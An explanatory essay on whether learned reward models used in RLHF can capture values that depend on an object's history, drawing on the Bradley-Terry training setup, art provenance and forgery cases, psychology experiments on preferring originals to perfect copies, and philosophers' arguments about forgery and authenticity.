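# Can learned preference models capture values that depend on an object's history?

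## What is a reward model, and what is it to value an object for its history?

A reward model, also called a preference model, is a machine-learning model that scores outputs or objects. Developers train it on people's choices between alternatives, and companies that build AI assistants use the scores to steer those assistants towards what people prefer. Many of the qualities people prefer are visible in the thing itself, such as whether an answer is clear or a summary includes the main point, but some are not. Suppose a woman owns a painting and a perfect copy that no available inspection can tell from the original. If she had to give one up, she would keep the original, because a particular painter made it and a machine made the copy. A scoring function that receives only an image of each canvas receives the same image twice, so it gives both canvases the same score and misses the difference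 that matters most to the owner.

How serious a limit this is depends on how people build reward models, and on what exactly the owner values.

### Learning a score from comparisons

Most reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a procedure for pursuing goals that are hard to write down as rules. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the version that OpenAI established in 2022 with InstructGPT. It starts with an assistant, a language model that already answers questions rather than only continuing text. People compare several answers to the same prompt and mark which they prefer. For InstructGPT, they ranked four to nine answers at a time, and the developers split each ranking into pairs, so nine answers yielded 36 comparisons. The developers then fit the reward model to these comparisons, usually by adding a small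 final layer to a language model so that it outputs a single number. Finally, the assistant answers a set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant from drifting too far from its original version.

At no point does anybody have to write down a score. People only choose, and the scores come out of a statistical assumption about how choices arise, the Bradley-Terry model:

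P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and the logistic function σ turns their difference into a probability. If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the difference is 2, and the model predicts that an evaluator will pick A with probability σ(2), about 0.88. Scores of 103 and 101 give the same prediction because only the difference matters. Equal scores give a probability of σ(0) = 0.5.

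Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing a loss, which for each pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The loss is about 0.69 when the two scores are equal and about 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 higher.

This procedure does not require the scores to represent accurately what people care about. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, prefer the name "reward model" because developers use these models as a target for optimisation, which need not be an accurate representation of human values. A reward model that represented the owner's attachment to her painting would therefore do more than its builders usually require.

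### What the evaluator and the model receive

A reward model can respond only to what is in its input. For a chat assistant, the input is the prompt and one candidate answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a wider range of inputs, such as the exact state of a simulated robot and its actions, raw images from a video game, or language and vision together. The evaluator sees the outputs on a screen. An object's observable features are everything about it that the model receives as input or the evaluator sees on the screen. A caption with the painter's name is an observable feature if it is part of the input, but the fact that the painter painted the picture is not.

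Authorship can be hard to detect even when there is no perfect copy. In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of the same textbook, Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one by OpenAI's GPT-4o. He omits the names and asks which poem is better and which model wrote which. A reader who cared about authorship would have to guess. Lambert also observes that a reward model is meant to map text on a screen to a single number, while factors outside the problem's specification influence the real decision. His example is that people's preferences shift as they label many items in a row. An evaluator's private belief about who wrote the text would be another such influence, and the record of the choice would not include it.

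Instead of training a reward model, developers often ask a general large language model (LLM) to compare answers. This LLM judge receives instructions, a user's question and two answers, and writes a verdict. Lambert reproduces an influential prompt of this kind from MT-Bench, a test of chat assistants. It calls for an impartial comparison of qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and includes the line "Do not favor certain names of the assistants." That line is sensible in a contest between chatbots, because a famous name could sway the verdict, but it also rules out, by design, any weight on who made the answer. Without retraining the LLM judge, a user can tell it that origin matters and paste in an ownership record, whereas a reward model gives origin whatever weight it learned from its training comparisons.

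### The duplicate test

A value is history-dependent if it can differ between two objects with the same present features because their pasts differ. One test is to ask whether an exact duplicate of the object would be worth as much. If the owner of a painting would be as happy with a duplicate, she values the painting for its look. If she would not, part of what she values may lie in its past. Her reason could also lie in the present, because duplicates can change an object's surroundings. A rare stamp, for example, loses its rarity once a thousand copies turn up, since rarity depends on what else exists now. The test therefore has to hold the present surroundings fixed along with the object.

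In *The Conception of Intrinsic Value*, the philosopher G. E. Moore (1922) defined a kind of value as intrinsic when the degree to which a thing has it, if at all, "depends solely on the intrinsic nature of the thing in question". He concluded that anything exactly like the thing must have the same value to the same degree. The extra worth of an original over its perfect copy therefore cannot be intrinsic in this sense.

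Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) argue in *A Distinction in Value* that people can value a thing for its own sake because of its relations to other things. One of their examples is an original artwork, valued for its causal relation to the artist. The original's extra worth therefore need not be instrumental, as it would be if the owner merely used the work to get something else, such as pleasure or a feeling of closeness to the painter. They consider the objection that a dress of Princess Diana's is only a means of connecting its owner with her. They reply that the wish for a connection may well explain how an admirer came to prize the dress, but it does not follow that the admirer simply finds the dress useful for some purpose.

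Fletcher (2009), in *Sentimental Value*, adds two pieces of everyday evidence against the instrumental reading. People refuse to trade a keepsake for something that would give them more of the same pleasure, and if they do give it up for some greater good, they can reasonably regret it. Many also cherish the belongings of a dead friend or relative while knowing that they would be less unhappy without them. Fletcher doubts that any argument can conclusively refute the instrumental reading. The dispute changes little for a reward model, because even if the dress is only a means of connection with Diana, an exact duplicate that she never owned does not provide that connection, so the two still differ in worth.

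People can value an object for several kinds of facts about its past. For paintings, the obvious one is authorship. Another is contact with a person who did not make the object, as in Fletcher's example of the quill Shakespeare wrote with. Ownership can count without either, as with the dress, or with the furniture that J. Paul Getty bought for his museum. According to *What Is Provenance?* (Berman, 2022), an introduction on the Getty's website, Getty particularly liked pieces that royalty had owned. How someone acquired an object matters too. For Fletcher, a pebble from a loved one has a worth it would have lacked if its owner had simply found it.

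People may also value an object for being the particular thing it is. If the Mona Lisa burned, painters might produce even more impressive works. *Irreplaceable Value* holds that these could make up for the amount of value lost without fully replacing the painting. It attributes such irreplaceable value to good-making properties that nothing else can ever have again.

One object can have several of these at once, and a person need not care about any of them. Matthes points out in *History, Value, and Irreplaceability* that someone can value an object with a significant past without valuing it for that past. For example, someone might value a Roman jar only because it holds olives. How strongly most people respond to an object's origin has to be tested in psychological experiments.

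### Two senses of "history"

In machine learning, "history" usually refers more narrowly to the steps that an AI system has taken or watched during a task. A single frame of a video game does not show which way a ball is moving, so a reward that depends on the ball's direction needs more than one frame. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the standard remedy of giving the reward model a sequence of frames, or using a network that can take in a series of observations. This works because the earlier frames contain the missing information.

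An object's past before the task began is different from the history of the task itself. The painter may have finished the canvas three centuries before anyone photographed it, so a system that remembers more of the photographs still has no record of it being painted. The two kinds of history overlap only where the system was present, for instance if a camera filmed the painter at work or a household robot itself swapped the canvas for the copy. There are exact mathematical results on when a reward function can depend on the steps of a task, but they are easy to misread as results about the pasts of objects such as paintings.

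### Provenance and the evidence for it

The owner cares about provenance, meaning the object's actual origin, authorship and chain of ownership. A reward model can only be given evidence of provenance, meaning the labels, certificates, records and physical traces that indicate such a past. Art professionals often use the word for both. The *Provenance Guide* from the International Foundation for Art Research (IFAR) in New York defines provenance as a historical record of ownership. An ideal record would list every owner, the dates, the means of each transfer and the places where the work hung, from its creation to the present day. IFAR adds that such complete records are rare and that most works of art have gaps in theirs. The work still existed somewhere during the periods missing from its record.

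Good evidence can tie an object firmly to its history. A commode in the Getty Museum has an inventory number on its back that matches an entry in the records of the French crown, which, Berman explains, is how curators know that Gilles Joubert made it for a daughter of Louis XV. Evidence can also mislead people without anyone intending to deceive. The same museum owns a bronze double head from about 1543, which it attributes to Francesco Primaticcio. At some point in the 1700s people took it for a Roman antiquity, and Berman suggests that this may be why Quintin Craufurd, who mainly collected antiquities, acquired it. The change in attribution did not change the bronze's past.

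People can also forge evidence of an object's history. In the 1990s John Drewe sold forged paintings in Britain with invented histories. The V&A's *From Artifice to Artefact* recounts that he planted forged documents in the artist archives of the Tate and the Institute of Contemporary Arts. At the National Art Library, part of the V&A museum in London, he replaced old exhibition catalogues with forgeries that listed the paintings, so a buyer who checked there would have found false evidence for their histories. One of the fake catalogues is now an exhibit. According to the V&A's catalogue entry, Drewe put it in a volume of O'Hana Gallery publications in place of the genuine one. A London court convicted him and his accomplice John Myatt of conspiracy to defraud in February 1999.

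### The painting and its copy, in numbers

Suppose the original is worth 10 to its owner and the perfect copy 1. The units are arbitrary, and only the gap of 9 matters. If a reward model gave the two canvases exactly these scores, the Bradley-Terry formula would predict that she picks the original with probability σ(9), or about 0.9999, and takes the copy roughly once in 8,000 choices.

Now suppose the model receives only a photograph of each canvas, and the two photographs are identical. The scores are then equal whatever the training data contain, so the gap is 0 instead of 9 and the predicted probability is 0.5. More training does not help, because the loss on this pair is 0.69 for any setting of the model's parameters. If each photograph is labeled "original" or "copy", the model can learn the full gap, but the gap then depends on the labels. If someone switches them, the copy scores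 10 and the original 1, although the owner still cares about the one the painter made.

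## Do people value originals above perfect copies, and why?

Many people do value an original above a perfect copy, and some children do so before they start school. Psychologists often trace this preference to psychological essentialism, the tendency to treat things as having a hidden nature that makes them what they are. For example, if someone dyed a tiger's coat black, most people would still call it a tiger, because they think its nature came from its parents and lies inside it. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) describes essentialism as cross-cultural and notes that it appears in children as young as three or four.

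People can think about a single object in the same way. Suppose a girl has slept with one blanket since she was born. A second blanket of the same kind, from the same factory, is just as soft, but she didn't sleep with it all those nights. If she sees those nights as part of what makes the blanket hers, even an exact copy can't replace it.

### Children and the copying machine

*Children Prefer Certain Individuals over Perfect Duplicates* (Hood and Bloom, 2008) tested whether children value originals above identical copies. Children aged three to six saw a scientific-looking machine that appeared to copy any object but was really a conjurer's cabinet, according to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*. The children were less likely to accept an identical replacement for a blanket, soft toy or other object they were emotionally attached to than for a toy they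 merely liked best. They may have liked that toy for what it does, and a copy would do the same things.

In another experiment, the machine appeared to copy a cup or spoon that had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II. Children often valued the Queen's object above the copy, but showed no such preference for another kind of valuable object. Hood's group reports in The Psychologist that the children considered copied silver objects physically equivalent to the originals, which suggests that their preference didn't come from doubts about the quality of the copy.

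As people get older, they treat a wider range of objects as special. Frazier and Gelman (2009), in *Developmental Changes in Judgments of Authentic Objects*, showed pairs of photographs to 112 children and 119 college students and asked which object belonged in a museum and which they would like to have. Preschoolers chose authentic objects for the museum only when the objects were linked to someone famous. Older children also recognized other kinds of history.

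Adults make finer distinctions. Frazier, Gelman and colleagues (2009), in *Picasso Paintings, Moon Rocks, and Hand-Written Beatles Lyrics*, asked 125 students in Britain and 119 in the United States about authentic objects and matched inauthentic ones. The students rated the authentic objects as more valuable and more desirable to keep and to touch. However, they thought authenticity made an object more suitable for a museum only when its history was not personal, which excludes objects such as a baby blanket. Students who had owned an attachment object as children also valued authentic objects more, so personal experience seems to affect how much people care about an object's history.

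Information about origin can even change how people judge what they see. In *What's wrong with an art fake?*, Wolz and Carbon showed 34 people without art training prints of eight paintings by famous artists. Each participant saw every painting twice, once as an "original" and once as a "copy", and the two prints differed only in whether they had a frame. The researchers avoided the word "forgery" so that moral disapproval would not affect the answers. Participants rated the "copies" lower for quality, emotional value, the pleasure of looking at them and the artist's talent. Of the eight ratings, only familiarity did not change reliably.

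Wolz and Carbon suggest that people may dislike the fact that a picture is a copy, then justify the feeling by finding fault with the picture. Participants may also assume that someone who copies has less talent. Either way, ratings of quality can reflect a preference about origin, and someone who saw only the ratings would conclude that the pictures looked different.

### Five possible reasons

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for the preference for originals. Each suggests a different change that should reduce the gap in value between original and copy.

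| Explanation | Why the original is worth more | What should reduce the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Contagion | It keeps something of the person who touched or made it | Sterilizing it, or replacing the parts that person touched |
| Achievement | It came from a creative act, and the copy did not | Learning that the second maker had the same idea independently |
| Uniqueness | Only one exists | Making the other object equally rare |
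| Resale price | Other people will pay more for it | Forbidding resale |
| Signaling | Owning it impresses other people | Keeping the ownership secret |

Several of these can be true at once, and they need not apply to the same objects.

### Contact and resale price

Celebrity possessions are useful for studying contagion because their value usually doesn't depend on the achievement of making them. A film star's sweater, for example, is an ordinary sweater that someone else made. Newman, Diesendruck and Bloom (2011), in *Celebrity Contagion and the Value of Objects*, compared contagion with two other explanations of that value. One is resale demand, and the other is association, in which the sweater is valuable because it reminds people of the star.

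In the first experiment in *Revisiting celebrity contagion and the value of objects*, Chan, Jin and colleagues varied whether an object's owner was famous and whether the owner was a good person, a bad one or a mixture. The owner's moral standing accounted for about 22% of the variation in how people valued the objects, and fame for about 5%. Moral standing also affected how much people wanted to touch the object, while fame mainly affected how much demand they expected from other buyers. The pattern of valuations was therefore closer to that of the desire for contact than to that of expected demand. However, when the researchers tested statistically whether either of these explained the owner's effect on valuations, they found weak effects or none.

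The next experiment varied contact and resale directly. As ScienceBlog's *George Clooney or Saddam Hussein?* describes, participants considered possessions that had been sterilized or that they could not resell. Less contact made people less willing to buy a liked celebrity's possession and more willing to buy a despised owner's. Stronger resale demand made people more willing to buy in both cases. Resale price is therefore part of the explanation, but not all of it. Chan and colleagues also point out that the resale explanation is circular, because it leaves open why the other buyers want the sweater.

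Real buyers seem to care about contact too. *Physical contact influences how much people pay at celebrity auctions* (Newman and Bloom, 2014) analyzed sales from the estates of John F. Kennedy and Jacqueline Onassis, of Marilyn Monroe, and of the fraudster Bernard Madoff and his wife Ruth. Raters who did not know the hypothesis estimated how much contact the owner had had with each item (Yale Daily News, 2014). Items that Kennedy or Monroe had probably handled a lot sold for more than items they had hardly touched, but more contact with Bernard Madoff meant a lower price (domain-b, *Celebrity touch raises auction prices*, 2014).

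People viewed Ruth Madoff neither positively nor negatively, and contact made no difference to the prices of her belongings. If clothes and jewelry simply sold better than hallway furniture, hers should have too. According to Smithsonian Magazine, contact also stopped mattering for items that sold above $10,000. Those buyers may think more about investment or an item's place in history.

Newman and Bloom followed the auction study with an experiment in which 435 volunteers said what they would bid for a celebrity's sweater. According to *Researchers find people pay more at auctions* (2014), they compared the effects of sterilizing the sweater and banning its resale. Sterilizing lowered bids when people liked the owner and raised them when they did not. Signaling does not easily explain this, since a sterilized sweater would impress a visitor as much as an unwashed one. A direct test of signaling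 would vary whether anyone else could find out about the purchase.

People also seem to have fairly specific ideas about where a celebrity's influence is located. *Transforming Celebrity Objects* reports that when someone replaces parts of a celebrity's possession, the extra value survives only in objects made of material the celebrity touched directly. It compares the imagined influence to a residue on the object rather than a germ that can spread to new parts. Mere association doesn't easily explain this, because a repaired chair could still remind its owner of the person who sat in it.

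The evidence is mixed on whether this belief extends to abilities. Kristan Marchak and colleagues asked whether Serena Williams's racquet could make someone a better tennis player, and PsyPost reports that people generally did not believe abilities pass through objects. But Chan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people expected to perform better with equipment that a star athlete had touched. Someone may want to own the racquet even if they don't believe it would improve their game.

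### The creative act and the maker's hand

For artworks, contact and achievement usually go together, because the person who had the idea also made the object. Newman and Bloom (2012), in *Art and Authenticity*, tried to separate them in five experiments with imaginary cases of duplication. Jarrett (2012), in *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork*, describes two of the experiments.

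In one experiment, 180 people estimated the value of two paintings of the same covered bridge. Half of them read that two artists had painted the scene by coincidence, and the others read that one artist had seen the other's painting and copied it. The researchers told everyone that only one of each painting existed. People who read about a coincidence gave the paintings similar values. Those who read that one was a copy valued it especially low and the earlier painting especially high. Achievement explains the change, because a copyist starts from somebody else's solution. Uniqueness and contagion do not explain it, because the paintings were equally rare in both stories and each artist had touched his own canvas.

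The other experiment varied how much contact the maker had with the object. In it, 256 people read about a sculptor who made a bronze or a craftsman who made a piece of furniture, either largely by hand or with machinery. They valued the sculpture much more when it was made largely by hand, but the method made far less difference for furniture. The difference for sculpture was even larger when the sculptor made only one cast. Uniqueness therefore seems to increase the value of contact, even if it is not the main source of that value.

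Other evidence also suggests that uniqueness alone doesn't explain why people prefer originals. *The Vanity of Small Differences*, a philosophical paper, raises the question of whether people prefer originals for their rarity or their causal history. Limited editions help answer it because every item in an edition is equally rare. Chan and colleagues cite research showing that buyers prefer items with low serial numbers, which they see as closer to the artist. However, rarity matters more to some people than to others. In Wolz and Carbon's experiment, participants with a stronger desire to own unusual things tended to mark the supposed copies down further.

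In *The Mind in the Object*, Kreuzbauer, King and Basu (2015) think people value art and some crafted objects because the maker's personal expression took material form in that one object, under the maker's control. They think neither contact with the maker nor creative performance captures the main reason. A watchmaker also touches the watch and uses skill to make it, but they expect a functional object to gain value only if the process makes it work better.

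They illustrate this with a marble sculpture of a soda can. If an artist models three different cans in clay and a machine carves each one in marble, each sculpture embodies its own moment of expression, so using a machine does not in itself lower their value. If the machine carves three sculptures from a single clay model, they share one moment and each should be worth less. An artist who carves all three by hand from one model avoids this loss of value, because the model then serves only as a guide.

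Kreuzbauer and colleagues ran six experiments that varied the kind of object, the production method and whether a person or software supplied the design. They found the effect for objects with symbolic meaning, but not for objects that people judged on function or appearance. They conclude that uniqueness, scarcity, touch and creative performance cannot explain it. Their account fits the weaker result for furniture in Newman and Bloom's experiment. The hands-on process may have raised the value of the bronze by giving the sculptor more control rather than through touch. Their account does not explain why people want a celebrity's sweater. They put possessions such as Kennedy's briefcase in a separate group, which people value by association, but this leaves them without an obvious explanation for the sterilizing results.

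People may also not consider a copy of an artwork to be the same work. Chicago Booth's *Why We'll Invest in a Banksy* describes an experiment in which George Newman, Daniel Bartels and Rosanna Smith invented an object called Tamble. A student had made a wax model, taken a rubber mold from it and poured in liquid plastic. The researchers told half the participants that Tamble was a sculpture and half that it was a tool. Those who were told it was a tool tended to accept another casting as Tamble. Those who were told it was a sculpture were more reluctant, especially if someone other than the student had made the new casting.

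The researchers also asked people about a duplicate of a painting. Either the artist or an assistant had painted the original. Some participants who believed that the artist had painted it reasoned that he had never touched or seen the duplicate, so the duplicate could not be the original. One who had read about the assistant thought that "the duplicate is not missing the element of him being the painter". What a copy can lack therefore depends partly on how the original was made.

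### Believing that one made something

In most of these experiments the object's past was part of a story, so what people believed about it matched what had happened. *How beliefs about self-creation inflate value in the human brain* (Koster, Sharot and colleagues, 2015) separated belief from history. Its 19 participants priced pictures of 80 shoes, then assembled 40 of them on a website by following instructions and watched videos of someone assembling the other 40. There were so many shoes that participants later misremembered which ones they had made.

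When participants priced the shoes again, they raised the value of those they believed they had made. The increase was about as large when the belief was false, and actually having made a shoe had no detectable effect. The researchers then told 26 other participants which shoes they had made, giving false information half of the time, and these participants also placed a higher value on shoes they believed were their own work. Both samples were small. People may still care about an object's real history as well as their beliefs about it. A man who wants his grandfather's watch will pay for the wrong watch if the dealer convinces him it is the right one, and he will be upset when he finds out. The amount he paid reflects what he believed about the watch at the time.

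Across three studies by Carson and colleagues, 651 adults in the United States and Britain each recalled one creative work they had made on their own and one they had made with AI assistance. They rated how authentic they had felt while making each, on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages were 6.14 without AI and 4.95 with it in the first study, 6.21 and 4.97 in the second, and 6.15 and 5.30 in the third.

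In the second study, participants also rated how much of their love each work contained. The average was 5.60 for the work they made alone and 3.92 for the AI-assisted one. Statistically, this difference accounted for about 55% of the gap in authenticity. The third study tested whether love causes people to see a work as more authentic. Some participants read a passage about the passion that goes into creative work, and others read that such work can be routine. The passages did not reliably change love or authenticity, so the causal claim remains unproven.

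These ratings measure the makers' own experience, not what an audience would pay, though Carson and colleagues cite several studies in which audiences thought less of a work once they learned that AI had helped make it. In their own studies, Carson and colleagues did not assign anyone to work with or without AI. In the second study, 59 people chose a craft or hobby project as their solo work and 25 chose one as their AI-assisted work, so part of the gap may come from differences between the projects.

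After the researchers adjusted for how much effort people said they had put in, the gap in authenticity remained but the gap in perceived quality disappeared. The gap in price reversed, with makers rating the AI-assisted work as more expensive at the same level of effort. Makers evidently distinguish how authentic a work feels from what they think it would sell for.

### Imagined purchases and missing replications

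Most of the evidence comes from people imagining an object and naming a price they never have to pay. They may also doubt that the copy is perfect, and value it less because of defects they suspect but cannot see. The children watched a machine apparently produce the copy, so they had less to imagine. The auctions involved real money, but nobody assigned the contact at random, so other differences between the items may have affected the prices.

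Bloom, Newman or Hood also took part in most of the experiments on copies and celebrity possessions, so independent replication is important. Chan and colleagues knew of no published direct replication of the 2011 celebrity study, even though other papers had cited it 388 times by July 2024. They planned to repeat its first two experiments with at least 1,200 people. They left out a third experiment, which relied on indirect priming, because its effects were much weaker and similar priming studies have often failed to replicate.

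Chambers (2025), in *Does a "contagion effect" explain high valuation of celebrity items?*, accepted the plan in May 2025, before data collection. The results do not appear to be out yet. Even a result that supported contagion would leave some doubt, because Chan and colleagues note that picturing a celebrity in a sweater also strengthens the mental association between the two, which makes contact and association difficult to separate completely.

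The evidence that people prefer originals is stronger than the evidence for any single explanation of why they do. Studies have found the preference in children and adults, using several methods and several kinds of object. The best evidence on how much it varies comes from an experiment that compared two countries and was repeated with a new sample.

### How the gap varies between objects and people

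In *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues (2014) asked 241 adults in the United States and India to imagine a machine that makes exact copies. Each person considered one of four objects: a painting by a famous artist, a sweater that had belonged to President Kennedy, a dinosaur bone or a moon rock. They estimated the monetary value of the original and the copy, and said how much they would like to own each and whether it belonged in a museum. The researchers combined the answers into one score from 0 to 100.

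| Object | US: original | US: copy | US: gap | India: original | India: copy | India: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 75.8 | 38.5 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 57.0 | 12.9 |
| Kennedy's sweater | 78.5 | 28.6 | 49.9 | 59.9 | 49.1 | 10.8 |
| Dinosaur bone | 83.6 | 43.9 | 39.6 | 73.0 | 45.0 | 28.0 |
| Moon rock | 79.8 | 49.0 | 30.8 | 76.0 | 44.0 | 32.0 |

The gap was larger among American participants than Indian participants for the painting and the sweater, which are linked to a particular person. Among Indian participants, the gap for the sweater was too small to distinguish from chance. The two countries did not differ reliably on the bone or the rock, so Indian participants were not generally indifferent to authenticity.

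The experiment had only about 30 people from each country for each object, and Indian participants may have cared less about an American president. Gjersoe and colleagues therefore repeated it with 609 people, gave every original the same market value of $10,000 and replaced Kennedy with each participant's favorite living celebrity. Indian participants now valued the original sweater above the copy, but the gap between original and copy was still larger among Americans for both the sweater and the painting. In both experiments, the researchers told people the original's market price beforehand and used it as the top of the scale, so the answers probably reflect that price as well as personal attachment.

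Gjersoe and colleagues cite research suggesting that Indians believe more in contagion than Americans do. Hindu Indian children were more sensitive to it than American children, and Indian adults worried about a wider range of transplants from immoral donors. Gjersoe and colleagues' own explanation is that American culture places more weight on unique individuals, and therefore on the things they make and own. Contagion would then matter only in combination with how much someone values the person it comes from. It also does little to explain why people want a dinosaur bone or a moon rock, which they value for its distant origin in time or space.

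These differences rule out a simple way of adding origin to a reward model, which would be to give every original the same bonus:

score = f(observable features) + b

The average of the eight gaps in the table is about 30 points. With b = 30, the model would underestimate the American gap for the sweater by about 20 points and overestimate the Indian gap by about 19. It would also give a bonus to the original casting of a tool, though people are happy to accept another casting. To match people's judgments, b has to depend on the kind of object, what happened to it and who is judging it. For a child's blanket, b may be very large for that child and close to zero for everybody else. For something Bernard Madoff owned, b can be negative, and even more negative if he used it every day.

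## Is it a mistake to value a painting for who made it?

Experiments can show that people prefer originals, but not whether they are right to prefer them. Philosophers have mostly approached that question through forgery, because exposing a forgery changes what people believe about a painting while leaving the painting as it was. The answer matters for reward models because, if the preference for originals is a mistake, a model that gives an original and its perfect copy the same score has not missed any good reason to value the original more.

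### The Vermeer that Vermeer did not paint

Han van Meegeren tried to make a career as a painter in the Netherlands after the First World War, but the critics thought little of his work. As Dutton recounts in *Artistic Crimes* (1979), he planned to forge a Vermeer, let the critics praise it and then reveal that he had painted it. They would have to admit either that they could be wrong or that he was as good as Vermeer. He used old canvases, ground his own lapis lazuli for pigment and found a way to make convincing cracks in the paint. He used only badger-hair brushes, in case a modern bristle stuck in the paint and gave him away.

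In 1937 the Boymans Museum in Rotterdam unveiled the result, *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus*. Abraham Bredius, an authority on Dutch painting, called it "the masterpiece of Johannes Vermeer of Delft" and found more feeling in it than in any other Vermeer. The forgery made so much money that van Meegeren kept his secret and went on to paint more than a dozen fakes. According to The American Scholar's *The Faux Arts*, he sold them through intermediaries, who told stories of lost pictures that had resurfaced. Hermann Göring traded 137 artworks from his collection for one of them.

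That sale led to van Meegeren's exposure. After the war, the Dutch authorities arrested him for selling a national treasure to the enemy, and he confessed that he had painted it. Some critics refused to believe him, but later tests of lead and radium in the paint confirmed his confession. He said he had made the forgeries to save Dutch heritage from Nazi looting. The New Statesman rejects this explanation in its introduction to its reprint of *The Van Meegeren affair* (Richardson, 1950) and says he wanted revenge on the experts.

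The confession did not alter the canvas, so if *Emmaus* was beautiful in 1937, it is hard to see how it could have been less beautiful in 1945. If it was never beautiful, Bredius probably praised it because he thought Vermeer had painted it.

Van Meegeren composed a new scene for *Emmaus* and passed the painting off as Vermeer's, whereas a perfect copy duplicates an existing painting. Some of the philosophers' arguments apply to only one of these cases.

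### Appearance alone

The writer Arthur Koestler thought that people who care whether a picture is an original or a reproduction are usually snobs. In *The Aesthetics of Snobbery* (1965), he tells of a friend who hung a Picasso drawing by her staircase because she thought it was a reproduction. When she found out it was an original, she moved it to a more prominent place.

Koestler assumes that a picture's aesthetic merit depends only on what people can perceive in it. People can't perceive that a drawing is an original and have to learn it from another source, so someone who can't tell the original from a reproduction has no aesthetic reason to prefer it. As Dutton summarizes the view, a buyer who pays an enormous sum for the original but has no interest in the reproduction is confused at best, as is someone who chooses a poor original over an excellent forgery.

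This argument allows for other reasons to care about authorship. A forgery sells for less once people know it is forged, it misleads historians, and the forger has cheated somebody. Koestler claims only that none of this makes the picture worse to look at.

The philosopher Alfred Lessing agreed with much of this, but he wanted to explain why forgery also bothers people who are not snobs. In *What Is Wrong with a Forgery?* (1965), he argued that *Emmaus* lacks originality. Vermeer developed his way of painting in the seventeenth century, and van Meegeren borrowed it long after other painters had moved on. Whether a painting is original depends on what other artists had already done, which nobody can see from the painting alone. Lessing therefore considered the lack of originality an artistic fault but not an aesthetic one. In his view, the critics need not be embarrassed to have found *Emmaus*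 beautiful, even though they were wrong about its place in the history of art.

Under Lessing's distinction, the owner of an original can say that her painting is a greater artistic achievement than the copy, but not that it is more beautiful.

### Learning to see the difference

The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought that authorship could matter aesthetically even to someone who sees no difference between an original and a copy. In *Arte y autenticidad*, the Spanish translation of a chapter from his *Languages of Art* (1968), he imagines Rembrandt's *Lucretia* hanging beside an excellent copy. Documents prove which one Rembrandt painted, and X-rays and chemical tests show that the other is recent, but the two look the same to the viewer, who would not notice if someone swapped them overnight.

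Goodman first narrows the question to whether the pictures can differ aesthetically for one viewer during a period when she can't tell them apart by looking. He does this because the claim that nobody can tell them apart covers every possible viewer, including future ones, so looking at the pictures can't establish it. Anyone who uses that claim to argue that the pictures are aesthetically the same is already relying on information from outside them, which Koestler wanted to exclude.

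He answers that there can, because people learn to see. Identical twins look alike to a stranger, but their family can tell them apart. People learn to do this partly by looking at each twin while knowing which one it is. In the same way, the knowledge that Rembrandt painted the picture on the left affects the viewer now:

1. It is evidence that there may be a difference she can learn to see.
2. It makes her present looking a form of training for seeing that difference.
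3. It changes how she should look, including which details she compares and which other pictures she recalls.

Goodman holds that learning to tell works apart is part of appreciating art, so facts that guide this learning are aesthetically relevant. The visible difference between two works can matter even if it is tiny, just as the almost imperceptible signs that you have caught someone's eye across a room completely change the situation.

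The same account explains why van Meegeren's forgeries fooled experts and now look obvious. In 1937 the experts had to judge whether *Emmaus* was enough like the known Vermeers. Once they accepted it, the next forgery had to resemble a group that already included a van Meegeren. Dutton thinks the later pictures contained more and more of van Meegeren's own mannerisms, and he finds it hard to understand how some of them fooled anybody. After van Meegeren confessed, people could compare a group of Vermeers with a group of van Meegerens, and the differences became clear. Amateurs can tell them apart today because they have better-labeled examples than Bredius had, not because they have a better eye.

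This is a good reason to want accurate attributions, but not a reason to prefer originals. Goodman says he has shown only that the two pictures can differ aesthetically, not that the original is better. Rembrandt once copied a painting by Lastman, and Goodman thinks the copy may be the better picture. His argument also makes authorship useful mainly as a guide to looking, so it does not address a person who simply cares that Rembrandt painted her picture.

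### Which works a copyist can forge

Goodman calls an art *autographic* if even the most exact duplicate of a work does not count as genuine, and *allographic* if an exact duplicate does. Painting is autographic, since a perfect copy of *Lucretia* is not Rembrandt's painting. Music and literature are allographic. An accurate copy of the score of Haydn's *London Symphony*, for example, is as genuine as the manuscript.

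The difference does not depend on how many genuine examples a work can have. An etching can have many genuine impressions, but a print from another plate is a forgery even if it is indistinguishable from them. The artist does not always have to finish the work by hand, either. Holbein often drew on a woodblock that someone else then carved, and the prints from it were still genuine.

Goodman's explanation is that music and literature have a notation. A copy of Gray's *Elegy* is genuine if all its letters, spaces and punctuation are correct, regardless of who made it or what typeface and paper they used. Painting has no notation to distinguish the essential features of a canvas from the incidental ones, so the only way to establish that a canvas is the real *Lucretia* is to establish that Rembrandt made it.

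A chat assistant's answers are text, so on this account a duplicate of an answer is as genuine as the first copy. Authorship can still matter, because someone can write a new poem and claim that Gray wrote it. Goodman treats this as false attribution rather than forgery of an existing work. The encyclopedia entry *Art, Authenticity in* considers a broader view, on which any work's identity depends partly on the historical circumstances in which it arose. On that view, people can forge works in every art by giving them a false history, and two poets who independently wrote the same words could have written different poems.

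### What the artist did

In *Categories of Art* (1970), the philosopher Kendall Walton argued that history affects even what a picture expresses. He imagined a society that has no paintings but makes reliefs called "guernicas", which all have the colors and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* but have surfaces that jut out in different ways. Picasso's flat version might seem cold and lifeless to people used to these reliefs, although it seems violent and dynamic to people who see it as a painting.

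Walton concludes that what a work expresses depends on the category in which people perceive it. Which categories are correct for a work depends partly on its history, such as how the artist meant people to see it and which categories the artist's society recognized. Someone who knew only what *Guernica* looked like could therefore be wrong about whether it is violent.

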